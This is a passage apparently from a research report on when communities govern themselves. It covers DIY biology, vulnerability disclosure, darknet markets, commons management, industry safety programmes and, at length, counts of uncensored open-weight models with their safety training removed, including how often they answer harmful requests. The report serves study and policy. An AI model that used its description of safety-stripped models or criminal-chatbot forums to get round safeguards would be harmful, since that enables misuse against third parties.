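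Covid-19 was a harder test of self-governance. Members of an online platform called Just One Giant Lab formed a biosafety board and wrote guidelines within weeks, including a ban on testing anything on people without approval. Researchers later interviewed 12 people who had worked on projects there. Nine knew of the guidelines, and eight of them had received a grant that required applicants to tick a box saying they had read the guidelines. None mentioned using them. For model hosts, a tick box therefore seems to be a good way to spread awareness, but these interviews give no evidence that it changes conduct.

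The platform's leaders turned away one group, RaDVaC, on ethical grounds, though the board had stopped meeting by then. RaDVaC published instructions for a vaccine that people could make and give to themselves. It had already delivered materials to 70 people (*Self-experimentation, ethics, and regulation of vaccines*), so the refusal did more to uphold the platform's principles than to limit the vaccine's use.

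Johnny Stine, a Seattle-area microbiologist, sold injections of his own supposed COVID-19 vaccine for $400 to $1,000. He continued despite a cease and desist letter and a consent decree from the state's attorney general (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, *Purported biotech executive charged with introducing misbranded drug into interstate commerce*). Federal agents arrested him days after someone he had injected went to hospital (KUOW, *Seattle 'vaccine' peddler arrested for selling untested Covid-19 drug*). He received five years' probation and had to pay $246,986 in restitution (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, *Purveyor of fake COVID-19 vaccines sentenced*). Community disapproval did not restrain him because he worked alone and found his customers online, and legal action took a long time to stop him.

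### How much a clean record proves

Lalitha Sundaram argues in *Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* (2021) that debates about regulating DIY biology tend to overlook how much the laboratories already regulate themselves. She questions whether unregulated work is necessarily unsafe and whether official oversight necessarily improves safety. Mehlman and colleagues, who largely agree, found no reports of dangerous lapses in community laboratories and worry that heavy regulation would drive experimenters underground.

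Critics reply that voluntary rules bind only those who accept them. Mehlman and colleagues quote Landrain and colleagues, who wanted a "binding" way to deal with safety, and concede that amateur rocketry, ham radio and drone flying all combine self-regulation with law. Zettler, Guerrini and Sherkow (2019) worry that patients might give up effective treatment for cheap, unproven genetic interventions; a community laboratory's safety committee will never hear about most of those patients.

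The strongest evidence on Sundaram's side is the lack of disasters, and a short calculation shows how much weight it can bear. Let p be the chance that a laboratory causes a disaster in a given year, and suppose that n laboratory-years have passed without one. If the years are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

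(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. By the same rule, the insulin trial's roughly 20 person-years without an emergency were compatible with a rate as high as 15 per 100 person-years.

Suppose that 60 community laboratories have each operated for ten years without a disaster. With 600 laboratory-years of data, the true rate could still be as high as 3/600, or 0.5% a year for each laboratory, which would mean a disaster roughly every three years across all 60. The true rate may well be far lower, or zero, but this record alone isn't enough to establish that. The same 60 laboratories would have to operate for 5,000 years without a disaster to establish that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 a year for each laboratory.

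The rule also assumes that somebody would notice every event. If people noticed only a fifth of them, 600 laboratory-years would count as 120 and the limit would rise to 2.5%. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* describes laboratory accidents in general as frequent but usually minor, so a movement with hardly any on record has probably failed to record some. Home laboratories are even harder to observe, and Eireiner acknowledges that people who work alone may be underrepresented among the 23 biologists she interviewed.

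One known lapse in do-it-yourself biology involved a supplier. In March 2017, German authorities reported that a gene-editing kit made in the United States contained disease-causing bacteria, some of them resistant to several drugs. Germany restricted imports of the kit. ECDC's *Risk related to the use of ‘do-it-yourself’ CRISPR-associated gene engineering kit* (2017) judged the danger to healthy users to be low. The incident was minor, but officials found the contamination, and nothing in the movement's codes would have led a hobbyist to test a new kit for it.

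A clean record is also less informative when abilities change. In 2014 *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* reasonably pointed out that amateurs struggled with even rudimentary experiments and that trained biologists did the sophisticated work. In October 2026 Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warned in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on that inexperience, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The problem is worse for open-weight models, where years without a catastrophe from weaker models are little evidence that one released last month is safe.

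### Security research and the disclosure deadline

Security researchers who find a flaw in other people's software can report it privately, publish it, sell it or exploit it. In the 1990s many published flaws on mailing lists such as Bugtraq because companies often ignored private reports. Publication put pressure on the company to fix the flaw, but it also revealed the flaw to attackers before customers had any protection.

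Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the company first, then publishes when a fix is ready or a deadline passes. The CERT Coordination Center, a federally funded clearing house at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Project Zero, a Google research team, has allowed 90 days since it began in 2014. In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to fix it. Microsoft complained that the decision looked more like a "gotcha" than a matter of principle, and that customers might suffer for it. A month later Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for fixes that were nearly ready.

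Evidence that disclosure speeds up repairs is fairly good. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues estimated in 2010 that public disclosure made a company about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Project Zero reported that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. There was no comparison group, and the team mostly studies products from large firms with plenty of engineers, so its disclosure deadline may only partly explain these figures. However, Mitra and Ransbotham found in 2015 that attacks spread faster and to more targets when researchers published everything at once than when they used a limited channel.

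A security fix works only after people install it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited that May, but the attack still disrupted about a third of English hospital trusts. Reminders can help. After the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, Durumeric and colleagues found servers that were still vulnerable weeks later and notified the operators of half of them. Over the following days, about 39.5% of that group installed the fix, compared with 26.8% of those not yet notified. This is one of the few controlled tests of a safety message that mainly protects third parties, in this case the servers' users, whose passwords could leak. The message was specific, correct and easy to act on, and most of the operators presumably already wanted to be secure.

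Researchers also needed protection from the companies. In 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained a court order that stopped three MIT students from presenting flaws in its ticketing system. In a 2016 survey organised through the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 92% of researchers said they generally coordinated disclosure in some way, but 60% said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a company. Respondents were probably more committed to coordinated disclosure than researchers who did not answer. Many companies now publish a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who follow stated rules, and in 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research.

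Bug bounties, or payments for reported flaws, add a commercial reason to disclose them. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner calculated in 2013 that Chrome and Firefox had each spent less than $600,000 on bounties over three years, and that these programmes had found about a quarter of the flaws the two browsers fixed in released versions. But other buyers pay more. In 2019 the broker Zerodium, which resold flaws to governments, offered up to $2.5 million for a complete attack on Android phones, while Apple's top standard reward was $1 million. Coordinated disclosure became normal among people who wanted to report flaws, but others could still sell them.

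Open-weight communities could copy parts of this system. For example, a host could promise not to ban people who report a dangerous model, or could pay for reports of hidden code in model files. A deadline would achieve less, because a developer cannot patch copies people have already downloaded. Redistributors could replace the file they offer, which would protect new users who wanted the safer version.

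### Bans in online drug markets

Online drug markets, or cryptomarkets, run on software that hides users' locations, and customers usually pay in cryptocurrency. Market operators cannot call the police or enforce a contract in court, but they can delete a listing or expel a vendor and keep the vendor's deposit.

Silk Road, which opened in 2011, prohibited goods and services meant to harm or defraud people, such as stolen credit cards and contract killings. Its founder, Ross Ulbricht, presented this as a libertarian principle. The site allowed guns at first, then in 2012 moved them to a sister site that closed within months for lack of business. But Ulbricht did not always follow his principle when it was inconvenient. Chat logs from his trial show that he agreed to let a vendor sell cyanide, though a colleague had pointed out that it was a well-known poison for murder and suicide. Prosecutors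 also presented evidence that he had paid for several killings. None took place, and the jury did not have to decide whether he had ordered them, but the judge took them into account when sentencing him.

AlphaBay, the largest darknet market until police closed it in 2017, allowed fentanyl, and American prosecutors linked its vendors to several overdose deaths. By the end of 2018, some other markets had removed the drug. An official at Britain's National Crime Agency suggested to the Observer that their operators were trying to avoid police attention. A revived AlphaBay banned fentanyl and weapons in 2021.

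The bans made fentanyl harder to buy openly but did not end its sale. Broadhurst and colleagues collected listings from several markets in early 2019 and still found dozens of vendors offering it. A ban on listings also does not keep out mislabelled products. In November 2023 an undercover agent bought supposed oxycodone tablets on Incognito Market, and laboratory tests found fentanyl in them. No study seems to have estimated how many overdoses the bans prevented, which would be hard to measure because a customer who finds no fentanyl on one market can try another or buy from a street dealer.

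Vendor ratings are a poor substitute for testing. Christin found in 2013 that nearly 98% of the feedback on Silk Road was positive. Buyers can judge whether a parcel arrived on time, but most cannot measure what is in it, and the ratings exclude anyone the drug killed. A group of volunteer users called the LSD Avengers bought samples, tested them and published the results on Silk Road's forum. A Spanish drug-checking service analysed 219 samples from cryptomarket customers and found the advertised drug in 91% of them (Caudevilla and colleagues, 2016). However, customers chose what to send in, and a sample can contain the right drug at a dangerous strength.

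All of this mostly protects customers. The rules that matter to outsiders are those on weapons and poisons. The man who killed nine people in Munich in 2016, for example, bought his pistol through a German dark-web forum that had a section for weapons. Drug markets that banned guns probably made such purchases less convenient, and they lost little business by doing so, since guns were always a tiny share of their trade.

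The choice of banned goods suggests that operators cared more about avoiding attention than protecting people. Operators who mainly wanted to protect people would have banned the most harmful goods regardless of outside attention, but most kept selling heroin. The revived AlphaBay also prohibited activity directed at Russia and several neighbouring countries, a rule that could help operators avoid the police there but does nothing for victims elsewhere. A ban on fentanyl can save lives whatever the reason for it, but wanting to avoid attention gives operators no reason to look for fentanyl in mislabelled pills.

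### Conscience, reputation, law and money

Conscience explains some of this behaviour. Only 15% of the researchers in the 2016 survey expected payment for reporting a flaw, and the LSD Avengers earned nothing. Conscience seems to work best when doing the right thing takes only an evening or two. It is weakest in the people a community most needs to restrain, as Stine's customers found.

Reputation has a wider influence, as long as people keep the same name. A security researcher can get a job through published discoveries or lose one over a reckless disclosure. But an audience can also reward recklessness, as Zayner found.

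Legal threats gave community laboratories a reason to cooperate with the FBI and market operators a reason to drop fentanyl, but they also discouraged researchers from reporting flaws that companies needed to know about. A law that made it risky to admit having an uncensored model could likewise keep the users best placed to report a dangerous model from reporting it.

Commercial incentives reliably support safety only while safety is profitable. Gene synthesis companies have agreed to ship materials only to business addresses, but experimenters told Mehlman and colleagues that the companies don't check and that an invented company name is enough. Checking costs money and loses customers. Commercial pressure can favor safety when a payment firm threatens to leave, as operators of image-model sites and developers of open-source deepfake tools have found.

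A host or a well-known redistributor has something to lose in all these ways, while only conscience restrains a person who runs a model alone under a throwaway name. Rules that people adopt to avoid trouble also tend to cover the harms that cause trouble for them. An overdose leads to an investigation, but the subject of a fake sexual image circulating in a private chat may never learn that it exists, so nobody in the group has to fear a complaint from her.

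## Comparative studies of when self-governance lasts

A case history can suggest why one community kept its rules, but testing that explanation requires a comparison with other communities, including some that failed. Most of the comparative research covers villages that share forests, fishing grounds or irrigation canals. Economists have also compared companies that joined an industry safety programme with companies that stayed out.

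### Ostrom's design principles

When villagers share a pasture or a fishery, each gains by taking a little more, while everyone bears the damage. Until the 1980s many scholars assumed that users could not solve this problem themselves, and recommended government control or private ownership. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared resources for a long time, and in 1990 she proposed eight design principles to explain their success.

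In such a community, people agree on who the members are and where the resource ends. The rules suit local conditions, and those who take more also contribute more. Most of the people affected can help change the rules. Monitors who answer to the users watch for breaches, and penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences. Members can settle disputes cheaply. Outside authorities accept the community's right to make rules. Large systems are organised in several layers, with small groups inside bigger ones.

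Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested these principles against 91 studies. From the more detailed studies they took 77 cases and recorded whether each community had clearly succeeded or failed in the long run, and which principles it followed. They split three of the principles into two parts each. They counted a case as supporting a principle if the community followed it and succeeded, or didn't follow it and failed.

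| Principle | Supporting cases for each contrary case | Successes with it | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 11.7 | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Benefits match contributions | 10.0 | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Clear membership | 5.3 | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 5.0 | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Somebody monitors | 3.8 | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
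| Cheap dispute resolution | 3.2 | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Users help make the rules | 2.8 | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Graduated penalties | 2.3 | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Clear edges to the resource | 2.2 | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Outside recognition | 2.2 | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Layers of organisation | 2.0 | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Two forests in Nepal illustrate the first row. In Jylachitti, households paid two guards and supervised their work. In Dhulkhel, the local authorities paid the guards, villagers had no say over them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study. The municipality had also banned people from harvesting anything there, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always gathered, and few people complied.

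These are correlations, and in some of them cause and effect may be reversed. A study of 95 community forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. Most of the cases Cox and colleagues examined lacked information on several principles, so they had to test each one separately and could not tell which mattered once the others were in place. An author who already knows that a community failed may also be quicker to notice what it lacked. Ostrom (2000) observes in *Reformulating the Commons* that some communities with plenty of autonomy still do nothing to stop overuse.

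For open-weight models, the larger problem is deciding what counts as success. A well-run fishery still has fish for its members to catch, and a fisherman who takes too many hurts his neighbours and eventually himself. Chandra's *Order in the Warez Scene* applies Ostrom's framework to an illegal online subculture that strips copy protection from software and gives the results away. It has governed itself for more than three decades without pay or help from any court. By Ostrom's standards it is a durable institution, but its work harms software companies outside the group.

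### Close-knit groups and the people outside them

The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found something similar in *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986), his study of how ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, dealt with stray cattle. They could have used the law but mostly chose not to, and few of them knew what it required. Instead, they expected the owner to fetch the animal and make good the damage, kept rough mental accounts of who owed whom a favour, and gossiped about anyone who behaved badly.

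In *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, Ellickson (1989) argued that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that keep their members' combined costs low. These costs include both the cost of settling disputes and the gains members lose through bad incentives. A group is close-knit if its members deal with one another repeatedly and each has enough power and information to exert informal control over the rest.

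Ellickson's evidence came from whaling ships, whose crews often disputed who owned a whale that one ship had harpooned and another had caught. Off Greenland, British crews hunted slow, docile right whales, and a boat owned a whale for as long as its line held the animal. Sperm whales fought harder and often broke the line, so crews hunting them could usually claim a whale by harpooning it, as long as their ship kept up the chase. Both rules rewarded the crew that had done the hardest part, let others take an abandoned carcass, and left little to argue about. Judges generally adopted them. Captains met often at sea and came from a few small ports, so news of a cheat would travel home. American whalers went to court more as their industry declined, and Ellickson suggests this was because they no longer expected to deal with one another for long.

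In *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms*, Deal (2011) agrees that whalers settled disputes in ways that served the group, with little violence or litigation, but challenges Ellickson's account of how they did it.

Even if Ellickson is right, his theory covers only losses to the group's members. The whalers' rules determined who owned a whale but didn't limit how many a crew could kill. Model makers could likewise agree on how to credit one another's work without any rule about whose photographs they may use.

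### Responsible Care

Chemical companies provide a direct test of whether members of a self-governing group behave better than non-members. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. It listed more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and graded their own progress.

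King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using emissions data that companies must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that joined the industry association's programme started out dirtier than average and then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the study is better evidence that the programme did no good than that it did harm. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period, and without non-members for comparison, the association could easily have credited its programme for the drop.

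Two later studies by another pair of economists found mixed results for Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, found that plants whose owners had joined released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that joining cut accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. The accidents counted were work-related and killed at least one person or put three in hospital, according to their slides on the same research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

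The accident estimate is uncertain. Companies chose whether to join, so the researchers relied on regulatory pressure over pollution, which they assumed would push a company to join without otherwise affecting its accidents. But that pressure might also have led some companies to replace dangerous equipment. When the researchers instead matched similar plants, the estimated reduction was less than a quarter as large.

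Still, accidents fell under both methods, while pollution rose. A serious accident injures a company's own workers and stops production, whereas most of a toxic release drifts towards the neighbours. Companies had to report both accidents and releases to the government, so visibility alone doesn't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that members acted on the part of the code that protected them. If so, a community of open-weight users might adopt rules against malware in model files long before it did anything about fake images of strangers.

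From 2005 the association also required members to have outside certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). Outside checks may do little if they cover paperwork rather than results, or if members had already made the easy improvements.

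### Nuclear operators

In December 1979, after that year's partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police one another. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for oil companies in 2011 and described how it worked. Every two years, about 20 inspectors, many of them on loan from other operators, spent two weeks at each site. INPO then gave the site a grade from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president read out every grade to the chief executives of all 26 operators in a private room. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a 5 led to a shutdown.

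The operators' mutual insurer also charged more for sites with poor INPO grades, and it would probably have dropped any company that left INPO.

The best-known test was at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems from December 1984, including workers asleep on the job. Years of peer pressure, including more inspections and letters, didn't bring improvements that satisfied INPO, and the plant closed only when the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered it to shut. An INPO panel then condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several executives lost their jobs in 1988.

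Most writers judge INPO a success, including Rees in *Hostages of Each Other*, its main history. Emergency shutdowns became much less common, and the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gives INPO part of the credit. But the evidence is weaker in one respect than that on Responsible Care, because every operator belonged to INPO and nobody could compare members with non-members. The NRC was also tightening its own supervision over the same years. American reactors have run for about 3,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, but by the rule of three, that record is compatible with a yearly risk as high as 0.1% per reactor, or one meltdown a decade across the 104 American reactors.

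INPO also had drawbacks for people outside the industry. *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that on about 12 occasions in two years the NRC had not issued a safety notice because INPO had already warned the operators. INPO's reports were confidential, so the public learned less. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

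### Penalties, shared fate and the regulator

A simple inequality helps to explain why the two industries differed. Let c be what a precaution costs a member, and h the loss that the member would suffer directly by neglecting it. Let p be the chance that others notice the neglect and s the cost of the penalty that follows. Taking the precaution is in the member's interest if

c < h + p × s.

Suppose neglect costs an industry $10 million in lost public trust, and members share the loss equally. Each of 26 nuclear operators loses about $385,000, and each of 160 chemical companies loses $62,500. A precaution that costs $200,000 is worth taking for the nuclear operator even if nobody punishes neglect. For the chemical company, it is worth taking only if the expected penalty for neglect, p × s, is more than $137,500. These numbers are invented, and real companies differ greatly in size, but the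 example shows how shared fate weakens as a group grows.

For nuclear operators, h was probably large, because another meltdown anywhere could have closed the whole industry. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes their support for INPO to their recognition that one operator's actions affect all the others. Inspections raised p, and insurers, rival executives and the NRC all raised s. In Responsible Care, s was close to zero because the association had never expelled a member for breaking the code. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and suggest that self-regulation may need informed outsiders who can impose penalties.

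Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did more damage to the others after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the companies had set up their programme. This fall in h also gave each member less reason to worry about the conduct of the rest. Together with the pollution results, it suggests that the programme may have done more to protect the industry's reputation than to reduce pollution.

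If a breach hurts only strangers who cannot retaliate, h is zero. Apart from conscience, which the inequality leaves out, only the penalty remains.

### Seven conditions to test

King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective industry programmes tend to have outside coercion, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. The case histories and comparisons suggest a somewhat longer list of conditions. The table gives a way to check each condition and the evidence for and against it.

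| Condition | How to check it | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members feel the harm | Record who was hurt in each incident | Accidents fell at plants in Responsible Care (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran), while pollution rose | Some communities overuse resources they depend on (Ostrom) |
| Breaches are visible | Count how many known breaches members noticed | Communities did well when monitors answered to users (Cox and colleagues) | Outside certification had no clear effect on accidents (Li and colleagues) |
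| Someone controls a needed resource | See whether a person who is refused can get it elsewhere | Communities with clear membership did far better (Cox and colleagues) | Herders in the Sahel share overlapping pastures and negotiate access (Niamir-Fuller, cited by Cox and colleagues) |
| Exclusion costs something | Find out what expelled members lost and whether they returned | With no expulsions, members cut pollution no faster than non-members (King and Lenox) | Accidents fell in the same programme (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) |
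| Accidents are reported | Compare the group's records with those of hospitals or police | INPO circulated lessons from its inspections, and safety improved (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling) | American skydiving deaths fell while the parachutists' association recorded few injuries |
| A safer substitute exists | Ask what people give up by switching | Factory-made motors replaced home-mixed rocket fuel, according to the National Association of Rocketry | Many BASE jumpers hurt at Lauterbrunnen were experienced skydivers |
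| An outside threat is credible | Look for closures or prosecutions, and for changes soon afterwards | The NRC's order to shut Peach Bottom ended years of inaction (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling) | Communities did worse when governments challenged their right to make rules (Cox and colleagues) |

The evidence is strongest for visible breaches and control of a resource, because it comes from dozens of communities, including some that failed. It is weakest for accident reports and safer substitutes, where it comes from a few histories with no comparison group. Most of the counterexamples show that a condition was not enough by itself, but the herders and the skydivers suggest that self-governance can sometimes last without one.

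The evidence on outside threats looks contradictory partly because governments can threaten a group in different ways. Nepalese officials replaced the villagers' customs with a ban that few people obeyed. The NRC let operators inspect one another and stepped in when that failed. Australian cave divers similarly kept their own tests under the threat of legislation. Threats are also better at getting groups to write rules than to follow them. Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes, such as Responsible Care, only in industries that the public or the government distrusts.

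Nobody has tested the list as a whole. Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, more than the number of cases Cox and colleagues found. The conditions also come from the same histories they are meant to explain. A fair test would score communities whose histories were not used to draw up the list, preferably before their outcomes are known.

Such a test would also have to measure harm to outsiders separately from whether the group lasted, because visibility, control and exclusion help a group enforce any rules it has, including rules that don't protect outsiders. In the warez scene, for example, members can see one another's breaches, and expelled members lose access to private servers. This lets the scene enforce its rules, which cover the quality of the stolen software.

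## Measurements of norms and rules in open-weight communities

People who modify open-weight models usually post the results publicly under an account name, so researchers can count the models, trace who copied whom and check which rules the copies still carry. They cannot see what anyone does with a model after downloading it, so nearly all the measurements are of supply rather than harm.

### Counting uncensored models

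10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count of uncensored models on Hugging Face. It lists 3,471 original models and 8,164 repackaged copies that appeared between January 2024 and early March 2026.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, had already found 11,598 uncensored models, more than three times the number of originals in 10a Labs' later count, mostly because the two counts used different definitions. Lin and colleagues' figure includes 8,647 compressed copies, and adding copies and 547 blends of several models to 10a Labs' figure brings it to 12,182. Lin and colleagues also went back to March 2022. 10a Labs counted only models whose safety training had been deliberately removed, while Lin and colleagues also included models that never had any. The most popular of these, with nearly 20 million downloads, came from a mainstream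 company.

The two totals are close partly by coincidence, because Lin and colleagues stopped collecting in July 2025. A few months later someone released a tool that automates the work, and new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. At that rate, roughly 1,500 of the 3,471 originals appeared in the last four and a half months of the count.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) examined 8,608 repositories. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 6,500 models were tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

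| Count | Period | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs, originals only | January 2024 to March 2026 | Models with deliberately removed safeguards | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs, all models | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals, repackaged copies and blends | 12,182 |
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to July 2025 | The same kinds, plus models without safety training | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | To 2025 | Repositories of modified models | 8,608 |
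| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with certain tags | Over 6,500 |

10a Labs relied on a single AI classifier and did not measure how often it was wrong. Lin and colleagues tested a sample by sending 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models they had identified as uncensored and 22 they had not. The uncensored models answered 69% of the requests, three times the rate of the others, whose ordinary safeguards still failed on 23%.

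About 17% of the models that Lin and colleagues found carried Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" label. The researchers treat the label as a sign that Hugging Face had identified a breach of its content policy. But uploaders can also add the label themselves, so Hugging Face may have reviewed a smaller share.

### Who makes them, who copies them and who uses them

Many people make uncensored models, but a few accounts do most of the copying. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers, of whom 61% had posted a single model. Three redistributors posted 52% of the copies, and one of them posted 36%. Only 24% of producers also repackaged models.

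Not all three accounts would be willing opinion leaders. Uncensored models make up about 80% of the largest account's output, and it takes requests from the public in some 3,000 discussion threads. Declining those requests would mean giving up most of its work. For another of the three, uncensored models are a small part of a much larger conversion project, so dropping them or adding a warning would disrupt its work little. It is also unclear how many users the three accounts reach, because 10a Labs counted repositories rather than downloads, giving unwanted copies the same weight as popular ones.

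The remaining account's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. 10a Labs says that copies survive elsewhere, and argues more generally that removing a model's original page does little to reduce its availability. That is plausible, since originals have an average of 2.4 repackaged copies each. But one producer's 192 originals account for about 1,800 copies, and the other originals average fewer than two each. 10a Labs also did not measure whether downloads fell after the account disappeared.

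Applications give some hint of how people use the models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model, and classed 25% as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware. It classed the rest as "ambiguous", a category that could include both a writing aid for novelists and a thinly disguised hacking tool.

Lin and colleagues had two security specialists review 229 such applications. They judged 14 (6%) malicious and most of the rest benign. All 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling, which many people would not call malicious. Much of what 10a Labs had in mind, by contrast, was crime. Neither percentage is an estimate of f, the share of harm that comes from deliberate misuse, because one effective attack tool could do more damage than hundreds of abandoned chatbots. The 1,643 applications averaged only seven "stars",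 GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark.

Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models. Most were advertisements, but in the others experienced users taught newcomers how to set up private versions of criminal chatbots. These listings show that peer education already exists in this field, though it does not always reduce harm.

### How stated limits fade

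Developers often attach conditions to a model, such as a ban on using it for surveillance or harassment. Those conditions are in a licence or model card rather than in the weights, so a person who modifies the model has to copy them onto the new page.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often people do this. From 2,142,823 repositories on Hugging Face, they picked out 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses. They then followed 133,812 descendants and checked whether each still showed a restriction. The share that did so halved every 1.31 steps of reuse. After h steps, the remaining share is therefore about

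0.5^(h / 1.31).

The share of models that still show a restriction is 59% after one step and 35% after two. After three steps the exponent is 3 / 1.31 = 2.29, and 0.5^2.29 is 0.20, or about a fifth. Three steps is not unusual. For example, a hobbyist might fine-tune a developer's model for storytelling, a second person might remove the refusals, and a redistributor might compress the result.

A restriction may still apply legally after it disappears from the page, but people who want to obey it have no way of knowing it exists. By the seventh step, only 9% of models had enough public evidence to work out which rules applied.

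Licence conditions seem to persist better in ordinary software. Xu and colleagues traced chains of dependent packages in Python's main software library, starting from packages with strict licences about sharing code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average licence strictness of dependent packages fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. The researchers attribute this persistence to software's machine-readable records of which packages depend on which. The comparison is loose, because those licences do not concern harmful uses and a package that relies on another is not a modified copy of it.

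They also simulated some remedies. A rule requiring each model to inherit its parent's restrictions had no effect until a host enforced it in more than half of the cases with missing information, because many models have no ancestor with a readable licence. A rule requiring every uploader to declare some terms began to help at 25% enforcement. Either rule would make the records more complete, but that would not by itself make users follow the terms.

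### Model cards and use policies

Even the most popular models often come with no stated limits on their use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all (99.6%) had a model card and 85% had a stated licence, but only 21.2% had a reference to a use policy.

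That last figure depends on how the researchers counted Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a use policy for them, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so the researchers left it out. Counting it would raise the share to about 40%. Leaving it out seems right for judging norms, since few people will follow a policy they have to find for themselves.

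The amount of safety information depended mostly on which company had made the model. Popular models were no better documented than others, and downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. Users do not seem to be pressing developers for better model cards, at least not through their choice of downloads. However, the study measured safety information by counting safety-related words, and many of the passages it found were vague warnings that a model might produce harmful content.

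A use policy is also hard to enforce. Chae and colleagues explain that a user may never have agreed to it, and that 61.4% of the models came with permissive licences, which generally grant broad rights and leave little room for restrictions. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, add that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, so there may be nothing to license. When they wrote, no developer had sued to enforce its terms, although people were openly using image models to make sexual images that the terms prohibited.

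Commercial users ignore licences too. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored models, and 25 of them used at least one model whose licence did not allow commercial use.

Henderson and Lemley think many of these terms should be unenforceable. Companies also use them to keep out competitors, and the threat of a lawsuit discourages honest research. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to prohibit. Use policies could still state what a model's maker considers acceptable, but they can only influence people who see them.

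### What the makers of deepfake tools think

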